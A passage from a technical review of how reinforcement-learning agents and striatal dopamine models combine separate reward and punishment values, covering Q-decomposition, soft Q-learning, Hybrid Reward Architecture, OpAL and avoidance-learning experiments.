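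Each rule gives the two rooms the same value because the rooms differ only in which gain belongs with which loss. In both rooms, the gain values are 10 and 0 and the loss values are -12 and 0. A channel that computes its backup from its own values alone cannot take that pairing into account, so its estimates at the door are the same for both rooms, and no mixing weight can restore the difference. If the agent multiplies the worst-case loss by w, entering either room scores 10 - 12w, which is more than 1 when w is below 0.75 and less than 1 when w is above it.

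### Q-decomposition: evaluating the same actions

The earliest remedy makes both channels evaluate the action the agent actually takes next. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built an agent from several subagents, each with its own reward function and learning process. Each subagent sends a central arbitrator its Q-value for every available action, and the arbitrator takes the action whose Q-values have the largest sum. The agent learns the best policy for the total reward if the subagents use SARSA, but generally not if they use Q-learning. Sprague and Ballard published an equivalent method in the same year.

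For a gain channel and a loss channel the rules are

Q+(s, a) ← Q+(s, a) + α[r+ + γ Q+(s', a') - Q+(s, a)]

Q-(s, a) ← Q-(s, a) + α[r- + γ Q-(s', a') - Q-(s, a)]

where α is the learning rate and a' is the action the agent actually takes in s', the same one in both lines. Adding the two lines gives ordinary SARSA for the net reward. In the linked room the agent learns to leave, so both channels learn that entering brings nothing, and the sum at the door is 0. In the unlinked room it learns to take the first action, and the sum is 10.

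As with any SARSA learner, this agent's value estimates include the effects of its own exploration. If it picks one of the two actions at random a tenth of the time, it grabs on one in twenty visits to the linked room. Entering that room then has a gain value of 0.5 and a loss value of -0.6, for a total of -0.1. Entering the unlinked room has a total value of 9.5 - 0.6 = 8.9. The agent still chooses correctly at the door, and the small errors disappear as it explores less.

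The agent gives up the independence of its channels. Its gain value for the linked room is close to 0 only because the agent has learned from the loss channel not to grab. If the designer later decides that losses no longer matter, the room should be worth 10. Two best-case channels would have stored that value, but neither of these channels has, so the agent keeps taking the +1 until it happens to discover the better option through exploration.

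The design also offers little over a single SARSA learner when every subagent observes the full state. It helps in tasks where a subagent can ignore most of the situation. According to Russell and Zimdars, the local Q-functions can then sometimes use far fewer states and actions. Russell and Zimdars also prefer the design to one in which subagents only recommend actions. In the two-room example, if the loss channel only recommended leaving the linked room, the agent could not tell whether grabbing would bring a loss of 12 or 1.

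### Control problems whose solutions add

Since the max operator causes the trouble, another approach is to choose problems in which it drops out of the equations. Todorov's 2009 paper *Compositionality of optimal control laws* described a class of such problems in control theory, where the aim is to minimise cost.

In these problems the system has passive dynamics p, the probabilities with which it moves to each next state if nobody intervenes. The controller replaces p with probabilities u of its choice, rather than picking from a list of actions, but it can't make impossible moves possible. The cost of this change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between u and p, which measures how far u departs from p. If the system would drift left or right with equal probability, forcing it left has a cost of log 2, or about 0.69. Each state x also has a running cost q(x), and the task ends with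 a final cost f(x) when the system reaches one of a set of boundary states.

Let v(x) be the lowest expected total cost from state x onwards, and let z(x) = exp(-v(x)), which Todorov calls the desirability of the state. The controller's best choice of u can be worked out on paper, and substituting it leaves

z(x) = exp(-q(x)) × Σ p(x') z(x')

where the sum runs over possible next states. No minimum or maximum remains, and the equation is linear in z, so any weighted sum of solutions is another solution.

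This allows exact composition. Suppose that several tasks share the same dynamics, the same running costs and the same boundary states, and differ only in their final costs f1, f2 and so on. Solve each one separately. The mixture z = w1 z1 + w2 z2 + ... then solves, with no further computation, the task whose final cost is

f = -log[w1 exp(-f1) + w2 exp(-f2) + ...]

The best controller for the combined task mixes the separate controllers, weighting each in proportion to w times its desirability in the current state. Todorov tried this on a simulated arm with two targets, using a grid of about 20 million states. The combined controller moved the hand to one of the targets, depending on where the hand started, and could switch targets mid-movement if something pushed the hand. He described the results as preliminary.

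Under the formula for the combined cost, an exit that is good for either task is almost as good for the combined one. Suppose one task gives an exit a cost of 0, another gives it a cost of 20, and each task has a weight of one half. The combined cost is -log(0.5 + 0.5 × exp(-20)), which is 0.69, whereas the average would be 10. This is sensible when a hand can reach for either of two targets, but an agent with a loss channel usually needs an exit that is acceptable for both gains and losses.

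The class has two further restrictions. Punishments along the way must be included in the running cost, which all the component tasks share, so a loss channel cannot have its own stream of them. The noise and the controls must also act in the same subspace, so the controller can push the system only in directions in which it also fluctuates by chance (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012, *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*).

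### Hybrid Reward Architecture and multi-advisor learning

In 2017 a group at Microsoft Maluuba, a research laboratory in Montreal, went back to adding best-case values, this time with a different aim. Van Seijen and colleagues wanted faster learning. In their Hybrid Reward Architecture, or HRA, a neural network has several output branches called heads, each of which learns the Q-values of one component of the reward. The agent takes the action with the largest sum over heads. In the basic version the target for head k is

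Rk + γ max Qk(s', a')

with a separate maximum for each head. Van Seijen and colleagues acknowledged that the resulting total differs from the true optimal value and that following it does not in general give the best policy. They accepted this because a value that depends on one fruit or one ghost is much simpler to learn than one that depends on everything in the game.

They also tested a version in which each head learns the value of acting at random, replacing the maximum over next actions with the plain average. All the heads then evaluate the same fixed policy, so their values add up exactly. The agent picks the best first action on the assumption that it will act at random afterwards. In many navigation tasks this is enough to guide it to the goal, because the value of acting at random rises steadily as the goal gets closer.

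The first task was a 10 × 10 grid with ten possible fruit locations, five of which held a fruit in each episode. Each fruit gave +1, and the agent had 300 steps to eat all five. HRA had one head per location but otherwise used the same network as DQN. It learned clearly better than DQN, and that gain comes from splitting the reward. HRA did best with the random-policy target and DQN with the ordinary best-case target. Restricting each head's input to the agent's position and the head's own fruit improved HRA further and made DQN worse.

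In the second task, the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, gains and losses conflicted. The designers gave every pellet, fruit and ghost its own reward function and added a penalty of -1000 for touching a ghost. HRA scored 25,304 points from the game's fixed start, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier learning method. From random starting points it scored 23,770, compared with 15,375 for the human and 2,251 for the best earlier method. These scores don't isolate the effect of splitting the reward, because HRA also received the positions of the objects, a way to compute their values from learned maps of the maze, and added rules for exploration. The object positions were not enough on their own to produce HRA's score, since A3C, a standard deep learning method, scored 2,423 when it received them.

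Adding gains and losses on one scale also caused a problem for the Ms. Pac-Man agent. An early version reached about 10,000 points and then got worse as it learned more. When only a few pellets remained, the values of the ghost heads outweighed all the others, and the agent avoided ghosts when it should have finished the level. Suppose an agent wandering at random from some position has a discounted chance of 0.2 of reaching a given spot. A pellet on that spot contributes 0.2 × 10 = 2 to the total, and a ghost contributes 0.2 × (-1000) = -200. The trained agent would not wander into the ghost, so the loss values overstate the danger, and the estimate grows as the heads learn more of the maze. Van Seijen and colleagues rescaled the combined point-scoring values to lie between 0 and 1 and reduced the ghost penalty to -10, so the agent's choices depended on a balance they had set by hand.

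In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues showed what goes wrong when each learner updates its values using its own best next action. They call the learners advisors and the part that adds their values the aggregator. Suppose one advisor wants a reward on the left and another a reward on the right, each worth 1, and reaching either ends the episode. The agent can also stay where it is. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, going left or going right has a total value of 1. Staying is worth 0.9 to each advisor, because each assumes the agent will move toward its own reward next, so the total is 1.8. The agent therefore stays, and since the values are the same at the next step, it keeps staying and never collects either reward.

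Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. The two rewards need not be equal. With a reward of 1 on the left and 5 on the right, staying is worth 5.4 and going right is worth 5. They compare the agent with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between food and water, but point out that the agent, unlike the donkey, does not face a tie, so breaking ties at random will not make it move.

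One gain and one loss are enough to produce the same effect. Suppose that leaving the linked room instead takes the agent back to the door, still without discounting. From inside the room, grabbing scores 10 - 12 = -2. Leaving has a gain value of 10, because the agent could come back in and grab, and a loss value of 0, because it could take the +1 and suffer no loss. Leaving therefore scores 10 + 0 = 10. At the door, entering scores 10 and the sure reward scores 1, so the agent walks in and out forever.

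Laroche and colleagues proved that attractors cannot arise if, for every advisor, no action is worse than waiting a turn. They noted that navigation tasks fail this condition, since a step away from a goal is worse than waiting. With discounting, a loss channel also fails it as soon as it predicts any punishment, so the proof never covers an agent with a working loss channel. If a safe action is available, the punished action is worse than waiting, and if every action leads to punishment, waiting at least postpones it.

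They studied two replacements for separate maxima. If all advisors evaluate the random policy, there are no attractors and learning is certain to converge, but the agent plans badly over long horizons. In the two rooms, this rule gives 5 - 6 = -1 for entering either one, so the agent refuses the unlinked room as the worst-case rule does. The other replacement has every advisor use the action that the aggregator would choose:

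target for channel k: rk + γ Qk(s', b), where b is the action with the largest total in s'

This gives 0 and 10 for the two rooms. If every advisor observes the full state, the rule is equivalent at every update to Q-learning on the total reward, and the estimates don't include the effects of the agent's exploratory actions, unlike those in Russell and Zimdars' method. But the advisors lose their independence here too, and if each observes only part of the state, learning may never converge, because the aggregator's choice then depends on things the advisor cannot observe.

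In Pac-Boy, a simplified Ms. Pac-Man in an 11 × 11 maze, the shared-action rule scored about as well as separate maxima. When the experimenters added noise, the shared-action rule kept its performance, but separate maxima became very unstable. RD², a deep learning method from 2020, uses the same shared action, and *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) identifies this as the difference between RD² and HRA.

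### Soft Q-learning and its conditions

Mahajan and Seymour (2025) examined this question in the brain in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed. Animals' priorities among food, water and safety change from hour to hour, and dopamine neurons that project to different targets may carry separate prediction errors for each. If the brain keeps separate values, it needs a way to combine them.

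In one example, an agent chooses between a left path and a right path, then makes a further choice on that path. The rewards are two juices worth the same per millilitre. With equal weight on the two juices, the true values are 3.5 for left and 4.5 for right. Learning a separate best-case value for each juice and adding them with the same weights gives 5 for both paths, so the agent takes each path half the time, however carefully it chooses. The left path can lead to the most of one juice and the right path to the most of the other. On each path, the sum credits the agent with the best result for both juices, although no single further choice gives both.

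Switching to on-policy learning brings a different problem when priorities shift. Mahajan and Seymour simulated a task in which the rule about which juice counted kept changing. While a SARSA agent pursued juice 2, it kept updating its values for juice 1 based on behaviour aimed at juice 2, so its estimates for juice 1 deteriorated. When the rule changed back, the agent no longer had reliable values for juice 1. They call this interference. Scaling each prediction error by the current priority made learning somewhat steadier but did not remove the problem.

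Their proposal is soft Q-learning, which builds on Todorov's work. The agent has a default policy d and pays a penalty, τ times the KL divergence, for departing from it. The number τ, called the temperature, sets how much this matters. The prediction error for each reward is

δ = r + γ V(s') - Q(s, a)

with V(s) = τ log Σ d(a) exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

where d(a) is the probability of action a under the default policy. V is a soft maximum. For two actions worth 10 and 0 and an even-handed default policy, it is 9.3 at τ = 1, 6.2 at τ = 10 and 5.1 at τ = 100. A low temperature brings it close to the best-case backup and a high one close to the average. The agent then chooses actions with probability proportional to d(a) exp(Q(s, a)/τ), so the randomness in its choices matches what its backups allow for. Mahajan and Seymour see a mismatch here in standard Q-learning, where the values presuppose perfect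 choices and the agent goes on to make noisy ones.

Each channel learns its own soft values, and the theorem states that

Q = τ log[w1 exp(Q1/τ) + w2 exp(Q2/τ) + ...]

is exactly the soft value of a combined task, provided that the weights are non-negative and add up to 1 and that the combined reward is

r = τ log[w1 exp(r1/τ) + w2 exp(r2/τ) + ...]

The channels stay independent, and the agent can change its priorities by changing the weights without learning anything again.

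The theorem also needs Todorov's conditions, although Mahajan and Seymour's statement of it allows a reward on any step. Suppose a two-step path gives 1 unit of the first reward on its first step and 1 unit of the second reward on its last step, with τ = 1 and equal weights. Each channel's value is 1, and combining the two values gives 1. But the combined reward is log(0.5e + 0.5) = 0.62 on each step, which adds up to 1.24. The two results agree only if the component tasks have the same rewards until the final step. Discounting also breaks the agreement, because the discount factor becomes an exponent on the desirabilities. Actions with random results break it too.

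For gains and losses, the combined reward is a bigger problem than these technical conditions. If an exit brings a gain of 10 and a harm of 12 together, its combined reward at τ = 1 with equal weights is 9.3, so the harm has almost no effect. Suppose the linked room gives this outcome on the final step. The theorem then applies to both rooms, and entering either has a value of 8.6. The composition is exact because the two rooms are equally good under this reward, but an agent that maximises it will enter the linked room and end up with a net reward of -2. A higher temperature weakens the effect (at τ = 100 the combined reward for the same exit is -0.4, close to the weighted average of -1), but then the agent hardly departs from its default policy.

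Mahajan and Seymour acknowledge that their soft maximum is a different objective from a weighted sum, and they report that it can fit human choices poorly when people are explicitly trying to maximise such a sum. As an alternative, they average the soft values. This average is never lower than the correct soft value for the averaged reward, and the upper bound on the overestimate grows as the channels' preferred policies diverge. At τ = 1, the averaged value of entering is 4.3 for both rooms. That is correct for the unlinked room, but the correct value for the linked room is -0.4. The overestimate is large because one channel's preferred policy is to grab and the other's is to leave.

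Mahajan and Seymour's simulations mainly tested how well the method adapts to changing needs. In a grid of four rooms with three goals worth 5 points each, where the rewarded goal changed every 1000 episodes, soft Q-learning collected more reward than on-policy learners and returned to an earlier goal faster. All the goals were gains, and the only loss was a tiny penalty per step that applied whichever goal was rewarded. This setup suits the theorem well because the components differ only at the end, but it leaves out the conflict that makes gains and losses hard to combine.

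Another simulation modelled threat without any punishment. A simulated animal meets an unfamiliar object. It has one value estimate that starts negative near the object and another that starts neutral, and it weighs them by how strongly it currently believes it is in danger. It approaches, retreats and approaches again, as mice do. Its prediction of threat is high only during the retreats, which is also when mice show dopamine activity in the rearmost part of the striatum. Mahajan and Seymour say that plain addition or SARSA would produce the same behaviour, so this result does not favour soft composition.

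They also describe an experiment that could count against their account. In a task with at least two steps, an experimenter would switch rapidly between two rewards and check whether pursuing one damages the learned value of the other. This interference should appear if the brain learns on-policy, but not if it learns off-policy, as they propose. Most existing experiments on dopamine and multiple rewards involve a single step, so there is no next action to evaluate and all of these learning rules make the same predictions.

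## Striatal pathways that learn benefits and costs separately

Mahajan and Seymour's channels each compute their own prediction error, whereas the striatum seems to use one dopamine signal to train two stores of value in opposite directions. Most of its output neurons are either D1 or D2 neurons. Dopamine excites D1 neurons, which promote actions, and inhibits D2 neurons, which suppress them. A burst of dopamine strengthens the synapses (connections) that drive D1 neurons, and a dip strengthens those that drive D2 neurons. Over time, the D1 pathway should therefore accumulate evidence for an action and the D2 pathway evidence against it.

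### Parkinson's patients on and off medication

Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine, and the usual drugs for it raise dopamine levels. If dopamine bursts teach one pathway and dips teach the other, patients should learn mainly from bad outcomes when off their drugs and mainly from good outcomes when on them. *By Carrot or by Stick* (Frank, Seeberger and O'Reilly, 2004) tested this with 30 patients and 19 healthy older people of similar age, education and estimated verbal IQ.

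Participants repeatedly saw two Japanese characters, picked one, and read "Correct" or "Incorrect" on the screen. In the first pair, character A was correct on 80% of trials and B on 20%. The other two pairs had rates of 70% and 30%, and 60% and 40%. A person can come to prefer A to B by learning either that A is good or that B is bad. To find out which participants had learned, the experimenters then paired A and B with the other characters and gave no feedback. Patients off medication were better at avoiding B than at choosing A, and patients on medication showed the reverse.

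A review published in 2026, *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, still describes this pattern, although some later studies have failed to reproduce it. It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from learning. In one experiment, patients took their medication only after learning, and they still did better on choices between rewarding options. Collins and Frank, in *Opponent Actor Learning (OpAL)* (2014), cite this result as evidence that dopamine also changes how people weigh what they already know. They did not think this change in weighing explained everything, because raising dopamine in people most consistently impairs learning from negative outcomes, and that experiment found only a change in sensitivity to positive ones.

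Experiments on mice suggest that D1 and D2 neurons affect both learning and choice. Stimulating D1 neurons just after a mouse had chosen an action made it repeat that action, and stimulating D2 neurons made it avoid the action. In other experiments, stimulating the neurons while the mouse was still choosing shifted its choice as if the action's value had gone up or down.

### The OpAL model

Collins and Frank built both roles into one model, OpAL. It has an actor-critic design, in which a critic estimates values and an actor selects actions. The critic estimates the value V of an option and computes a prediction error from the outcome r:

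δ = r - V

V ← V + α δ

where α is a learning rate. The actor has two weights for each option, G ("Go", for the D1 pathway) and N ("NoGo", for the D2 pathway). Both are positive, and both learn from the critic's error:

G ← G + α G δ

N ← N - α N δ

Each rule can have its own learning rate. The step size depends on both the error and the current weight, so larger weights change more. The multiplication by the current weight is called the Hebbian term because it makes learning depend on how active the receiving neuron is.

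Suppose an option gives a reward of 1 on 80% of trials and nothing otherwise. V starts at 0.5, G and N start at 1, and all the learning rates are 0.2. Five typical trials go as follows.

| Trial | Outcome | Error | V | G | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.50 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1 | +0.40 | 0.68 | 1.19 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0 | -0.68 | 0.54 | 1.03 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.46 | 0.64 | 1.12 | 0.85 |
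| 5 | 1 | +0.36 | 0.71 | 1.20 | 0.79 |

An option rewarded on 20% of trials, with the outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, gives the mirror image: V = 0.29, G = 0.79 and N = 1.20.

To choose, the model combines the two weights into

Act = β(1 + ρ) G - β(1 - ρ) N

and picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(Act). The number β sets how consistently the model follows its weights, and ρ stands for the level of dopamine at the moment of choice. With β = 1 and ρ = 0, the two options score 0.41 and -0.41, and the model picks the better one 69% of the time. A positive ρ gives benefits more influence, and a negative ρ gives costs more.

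After five trials, N tells the model little that G does not. The Hebbian term makes them differ over longer runs. To see its effect alone, hold the critic at 0.5, so that each win multiplies G by 1.1 and each miss multiplies it by 0.9. After 20 trials, the average weights are:

| Chance of reward | G | N |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.21 | 0.29 |
| 70% | 2.19 | 0.44 |
| 30% | 0.44 | 2.19 |
| 20% | 0.29 | 3.21 |

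G separates the two good options by about 1 and the two poor ones by only 0.15, and N does the opposite. Dopamine therefore affects how well the model distinguishes options. When the model chooses between the 30% and 20% options with β = 1, it picks the better one 76% of the time at ρ = 0, 83% at ρ = -0.5 and 68% at ρ = +0.5. This matches the patients' behavior, since they were best at avoiding the worst character when their dopamine was low.

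Without the Hebbian term, ten extra percentage points of reward probability would raise G and lower N by the same amount anywhere on the scale. If that amount is 0.4, two options ten points apart would differ in value by 0.4(1 + ρ) + 0.4(1 - ρ) = 0.8 for any ρ, so two separate stores would do no more than a single one.

### Storing an option's payoff and its cost

Most actions that bring a reward also have a cost. A rat that presses a lever for a pellet first spends effort and then eats. Suppose the effort costs 1 and the pellet is worth 3. OpAL's critic settles near the average outcome, 1, so the effort produces a prediction error of about -2.1 and the pellet an error of about +2.1. With learning rates of 0.1, each round multiplies both G and N by (1 - 0.21)(1 + 0.21), or about 0.956, so after 50 rounds both weights have fallen to about a tenth of their size. Möller and Bogacz (2019), in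 *Learning the payoffs and costs of actions*, proved that both weights shrink towards zero in OpAL for any action that brings a cost and then a payoff, whatever the learning rates.

Their own model should end with G = 3 and N = 1 for this lever. It has no separate critic. The expected outcome comes from the two weights, and the error is

δ = r - ½(G - N)

If this error raised G and lowered N by equal amounts, the pellet would undo whatever the effort had taught. Möller and Bogacz therefore shrink the unwanted half of each update. They use a function f that leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by ε, a number between 0 and 1. This keeps what each outcome taught, but both weights then grow without limit, so they add a slow decay at rate λ:

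G ← G + α f(δ) - λ G

N ← N + α f(-δ) - λ N

Neither weight may fall below zero. These rules come from *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia*, a 2016 paper by Mikhael and Bogacz, who designed them to learn the average of an option's outcomes and their spread, the average distance from that average. Half the difference between G and N approaches the average, and half their sum approaches the spread. The lever's outcomes, -1 and 3, have an average of 1 and a spread of 2, so G = 2 + 1 = 3 and N = 2 - 1 = 1.

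The result is accurate if α is small, λ is much smaller than α, and 2λ = α(1 - ε). With α = 0.1, ε = 0.9 and λ = 0.005, G settles around 3.05 and N around 1.15, but this takes hundreds of rounds because the decay rate is small. Möller and Bogacz use less accurate settings so that the weights settle faster. In one simulation, the outcomes alternated between +20 and -20, and with α = 0.3, ε = 0.443 and λ = 0.093 the weights still came reasonably close to 20 each.

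The method needs the cost and the payoff to arrive in separate steps. If the effort and the pellet arrived in one step, the model would be trained only on the net outcome of 2, and N would not reflect the cost. The method also overestimates the payoff of an action that has no cost step. An action that yields 10 each time drives N to zero and, with the same settings, G to about 18, because the expected outcome is then only half of G. Möller and Bogacz avoid this by modelling free food in two steps as well, with a cost of 0 followed by the payoff.

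One test of the model used an experiment by Salamone and colleagues, in which rats could press a lever for tasty pellets or eat plain chow for free. After a dose of haloperidol, a drug that blocks D2 receptors, the rats ate 2.1 g of pellets instead of 7.2 g and 7 g of chow instead of 3.9 g. When the pellets were free too, the drug barely changed what they ate, so it had not reduced their preference for pellets. The model scores each option as D·G - (1 - D)·N, where G and N are the learned weights for payoff and cost, and D is the dopamine level, fixed here at 0.5. The best fit gives the pellets a payoff of 15.5, the lever a cost of 14.5 and the chow a payoff of 1. If G and N equal these values, both options score 0.5. Haloperidol makes the D2 neurons about 25% less sensitive to dopamine, which raises the multiplier on N from 0.5 to 0.62 and lowers the lever's score to about -1.3. The chow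 has no cost, so its score stays the same. The fit used four free parameters for eight measurements of food intake, so it shows that the model can produce the pattern but is a weak test of the model.

OpAL can also reproduce this kind of result. Collins and Frank simulated a similar experiment, in which rats had to climb a barrier to reach more food. They trained the model on climbing and eating as separate actions, so that climbing had only a cost and eating had only a payoff.

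The Parkinson's results favour OpAL. If a correct choice brings +1 and a wrong one -1, Möller and Bogacz's ideal weights are:

| Chance of reward | G | N |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.24 | 0.04 |
| 70% | 1.24 | 0.44 |
| 30% | 0.44 | 1.24 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 1.24 |

Here G is the same for both good options, and N is the same for both poor ones. High dopamine should then help people choose between poor options, but experimenters have reported the opposite in patients. Jaskir and Frank (2023) found the same reversal when they simulated the model in *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency*.

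Measuring how much synapses strengthen after a dopamine burst would directly test the two learning rules. Because of the decay term, Möller and Bogacz's rules imply that a strong synapse gains less than a weak one from the same burst, while OpAL's Hebbian term implies that it gains more. Dopamine recordings give mixed support to Möller and Bogacz's model, which requires dopamine to fall while an animal exerts effort. Single dopamine neurons do fire below their baseline during movement, after a rise just before it, but measured dopamine concentration in the striatum did not fall during lever pressing.

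### OpAL*: dopamine that follows the richness of the environment

If G is better at separating good options and N at separating poor ones, an agent should rely on G where rewards are common and on N where they are rare. Jaskir and Frank built this into OpAL*, a revised model. It scales the actor's training errors by the range of possible rewards and lowers the actor's learning rate as the agent becomes more certain about its environment. These changes keep the weights from shrinking to zero, at least over the 1,000 trials they simulated.

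OpAL* also sets its own dopamine level. It counts rewards and misses across all its choices, whichever option it chose, and from them estimates the overall reward rate, m, and its uncertainty about m. If m is within one standard deviation of 0.5, ρ stays at 0. Otherwise

ρ = k(m - 0.5)

with k = 20 in the main simulations. Where the options pay 30% and 20% of the time, m is about 0.25 and ρ is -5. The formula would then make the gain on G negative, so OpAL* sets it to zero, and the gain on N becomes 6β. Any confident estimate below 0.45 or above 0.55 shuts one store out of the decision, so with these settings the mechanism is closer to a switch than to a gradual shift of weight.

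The tests used bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options with fixed chances of reward. In the rich version, the best option paid 80% of the time and the others 70%, and in the lean version the rates were 30% and 20%. Jaskir and Frank ran each model 1,000 times at every setting in a large grid of parameters and measured how often it chose the best option. They compared OpAL* with four agents:

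- OpAL+, which has the same two stores but keeps ρ at 0
- "No Hebb", which adjusts ρ but lacks the Hebbian term and so amounts to an ordinary actor-critic
- Q-learning
- the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB), which keeps the average reward of every option and adds a bonus to options it has rarely tried

OpAL* beat OpAL+ in every condition. It also beat No Hebb, except in the simplest lean tasks after 1,000 trials, where the two did equally well. In lean tasks, its advantage over OpAL+ roughly doubled as the number of options rose from two to six. OpAL* also beat Q-learning and UCB when each agent used its best parameters, and its lead was largest in the lean task with six options.

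Lean tasks are hard for a value learner because trying the best option lowers its estimated value. Suppose all estimates start at 0.5. As the agent samples the 30% option, its estimate falls towards 0.3, while a neglected 20% option may still be at 0.4. The agent switches to that option, its estimate falls too, and the agent keeps switching until it has tried every option many times. In a rich task, the best option's estimate rises to 0.8 while the others stay near their starting value, so the agent settles quickly. OpAL* can separate the worst options from the rest early on without accurate values, because repeated disappointments compound in N.

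A higher gain also makes choices less random, which alone could explain the improvement. Jaskir and Frank therefore tested a version in which confidence about the environment raised the gains on both G and N. It did worse than OpAL* in rich tasks and learned more slowly in lean ones. They acknowledge that a wrong estimate of richness can hurt performance, and leave tasks that need a sequence of actions to future work. The results show a benefit in learning which option is rewarded most often, but provide little evidence about avoiding harm.

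Some experiments on risk fit the OpAL* choice rule. Zalocusky and colleagues let rats choose between a certain reward and a gamble with the same average payoff. After a failed gamble, D2 neurons were more active during the next decision, and stimulating them at that moment made risk-seeking rats gamble less but hardly affected cautious rats. OpAL* reproduces the effect of stimulation when ρ drops by a fixed amount. In a single-value model, making choices more random would instead lead cautious rats to gamble more. In another experiment, L-DOPA made people gamble more when only gains were possible, but not when losses were possible. Jaskir and Frank simulated this experiment with G and N set from the stated odds, so the simulation tests the choice rule but not the learning. Frank has since reviewed research on motivated behaviour in *Adaptive Cost-Benefit Control Fueled by Striatal Dopamine*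 (2025).

### Slow dopamine levels and biased values

OpAL* uses the background level of dopamine to weigh what the agent has already learned. In a preprint, Romero Pinto and Uchida (2023), in *Tonic dopamine and biases in value learning*, proposed that the background level also biases the learning itself. Their model stores P in D1 neurons and N in D2 neurons:

P ← P + α₊ |δ| - λP, where the first term applies only to positive errors

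N ← N + α₋ |δ| - λN, where the first term applies only to negative errors

The value is V = P - N. The decay rate λ is small and keeps both stores from growing forever.

The proposed reason the two learning rates would differ is that D2 receptors bind dopamine at much lower concentrations than D1 receptors do. Half of D2 receptors are occupied at about 10 nanomolar (nM), compared with about 1,000 nM for D1. At normal dopamine levels, roughly 50 to 100 nM, most D2 receptors are occupied and most D1 receptors are free. The effect of a small change in dopamine on each pathway depends on the slope of its receptor's binding curve at the current level.

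The simplest binding curve, c/(c + K) for a concentration c and a half-occupancy point K, gives an estimate of the effect's size. At 100 nM, the two slopes are equal. At 50 nM, the D2 slope is about three times the D1 slope, so a negative error changes learned values about three times as much as a positive error of the same size. At 200 nM, the D1 slope is about three times the D2 slope. If the learning rates are proportional to the slopes and decay is negligible, an option that gives a reward of 1 half the time ends up with a value of about 0.25 at 50 nM, 0.5 at 100 nM and 0.75 at 200 nM. Low background dopamine would make an animal pessimistic and high background dopamine would make it optimistic, even if the dopamine neurons signaled every error correctly.

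Romero Pinto and Uchida report that this mechanism can explain biased learning in both mice and people, and suggest that it may contribute to symptoms of psychiatric disorders. Other researchers have questioned whether the receptors' affinities differ at the molecular level. However, recordings in behaving animals show that rises in dopamine trigger chemical signals inside D1 neurons and dips trigger them inside D2 neurons, as the model requires.

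Without decay, this model behaves exactly like a learner with a single value and two learning rates, one for positive errors and one for negative errors. Splitting V into P and N could explain where the two rates come from, but it doesn't change the animal's predictions.

### One error for both stores

In all of these models, G and N (or P and N) learn from the same prediction error. A true punishment channel would receive harms as a separate input and compute its own error from them. The 2002 model of Daw and colleagues also divided one error by sign, but between two chemicals rather than two sets of neurons.

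Suppose a lever always gives a shock worth -5 and nothing else. A separate loss channel learns Q- = -5 and keeps it. In OpAL, N grows while the shock is still surprising, but stops once V reaches -5 and the error is zero. N's final size therefore depends on the learning rates and the initial weights. N can also grow without any punishment, as it did for the option that gave a reward of 1 on a fifth of trials and nothing otherwise.

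Palminteri and colleagues taught people about pairs of pictures. In one pair, the better picture lost money 25% of the time and the worse one 75% of the time. In another, the better picture won money 75% of the time and the worse one 25% of the time. When people had seen the outcomes of both pictures on every trial, they later preferred the picture that lost 25% of the time to the one that won 25% of the time, even though the first lost money on average and the second made money.

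Jaskir and Frank reproduced this by letting the critic learn the value of each pair. If a loss is -1 and a win is +1, the loss pair is worth -0.5 and the win pair +0.5. Avoiding a loss then produces an error of +0.5. This happens on 75% of trials for the first picture, so its G weight grows. Winning nothing produces an error of -0.5. This happens on 75% of trials for the second picture, so its N weight grows. If separate gain and loss channels learned from raw outcomes instead, the first picture would have Q- = -0.25 and the second Q+ = 0.25, and any positive mixing weights would favour the second.

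## Whether learning to avoid punishment needs its own channel

The picture experiment that Jaskir and Frank simulated grew out of an old puzzle about avoidance. When a rat presses a lever for food, the food keeps it pressing. When a rat hears a tone and jumps over a barrier before a shock comes, it gets only the absence of a shock, which is worth 0 on an absolute scale, yet it keeps jumping. *Contextual influence on confidence judgments in human reinforcement learning* calls this the punishment-avoidance paradox. An older answer, two-factor theory, holds that the prospect of safety acts as a stand-in for reward. *Multiple value signals in dopaminergic midbrain and their role in avoidance contexts* (Rigoli, Chew and colleagues, 2016) set out to test a version in which that prospect releases dopamine and motivates the animal.

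For a learner that keeps a Q-value for each action, the puzzle is narrower than it looks. Once a few shocks have taught the rat that staying put is worth -5, jumping at 0 is the better action, and because the rat never stays put again, nothing corrects the -5. The difficulty appears when punishment comes by chance and the learner has to compare two uncertain options. In a version of the picture experiment with points for money, the gain pair is A and B and the loss pair is C and D:

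- A wins 1 point on 75% of trials, and B wins 1 point on 25%.
- C loses 1 point on 25% of trials, and D loses 1 point on 75%.

All estimates start at 0, and the learner happens to settle early on the better picture of each pair. In the gain pair, its estimate for A rises to 0.75 while its estimate for B stays near 0. In the loss pair, its estimate for C falls to -0.25, so D, still near 0, now looks better. The same difficulty arises in Jaskir and Frank's lean tasks. An absolute learner therefore finds the gain pair easier, even though the true gap between the pictures is 0.5 in both pairs.

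People generally do not show this handicap. In *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning*, Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues (2015) showed 28 volunteers these four kinds of picture, with 50 euro cents at stake on each trial. The volunteers chose the better picture on 73% of trials in the gain pair and 74% in the loss pair. An absolute learner fitted to the same choices did so on 75% and 70%. By the end of learning, its estimates for the better and worse pictures differed by 25.6 cents in the gain pair and 15.9 cents in the loss pair.

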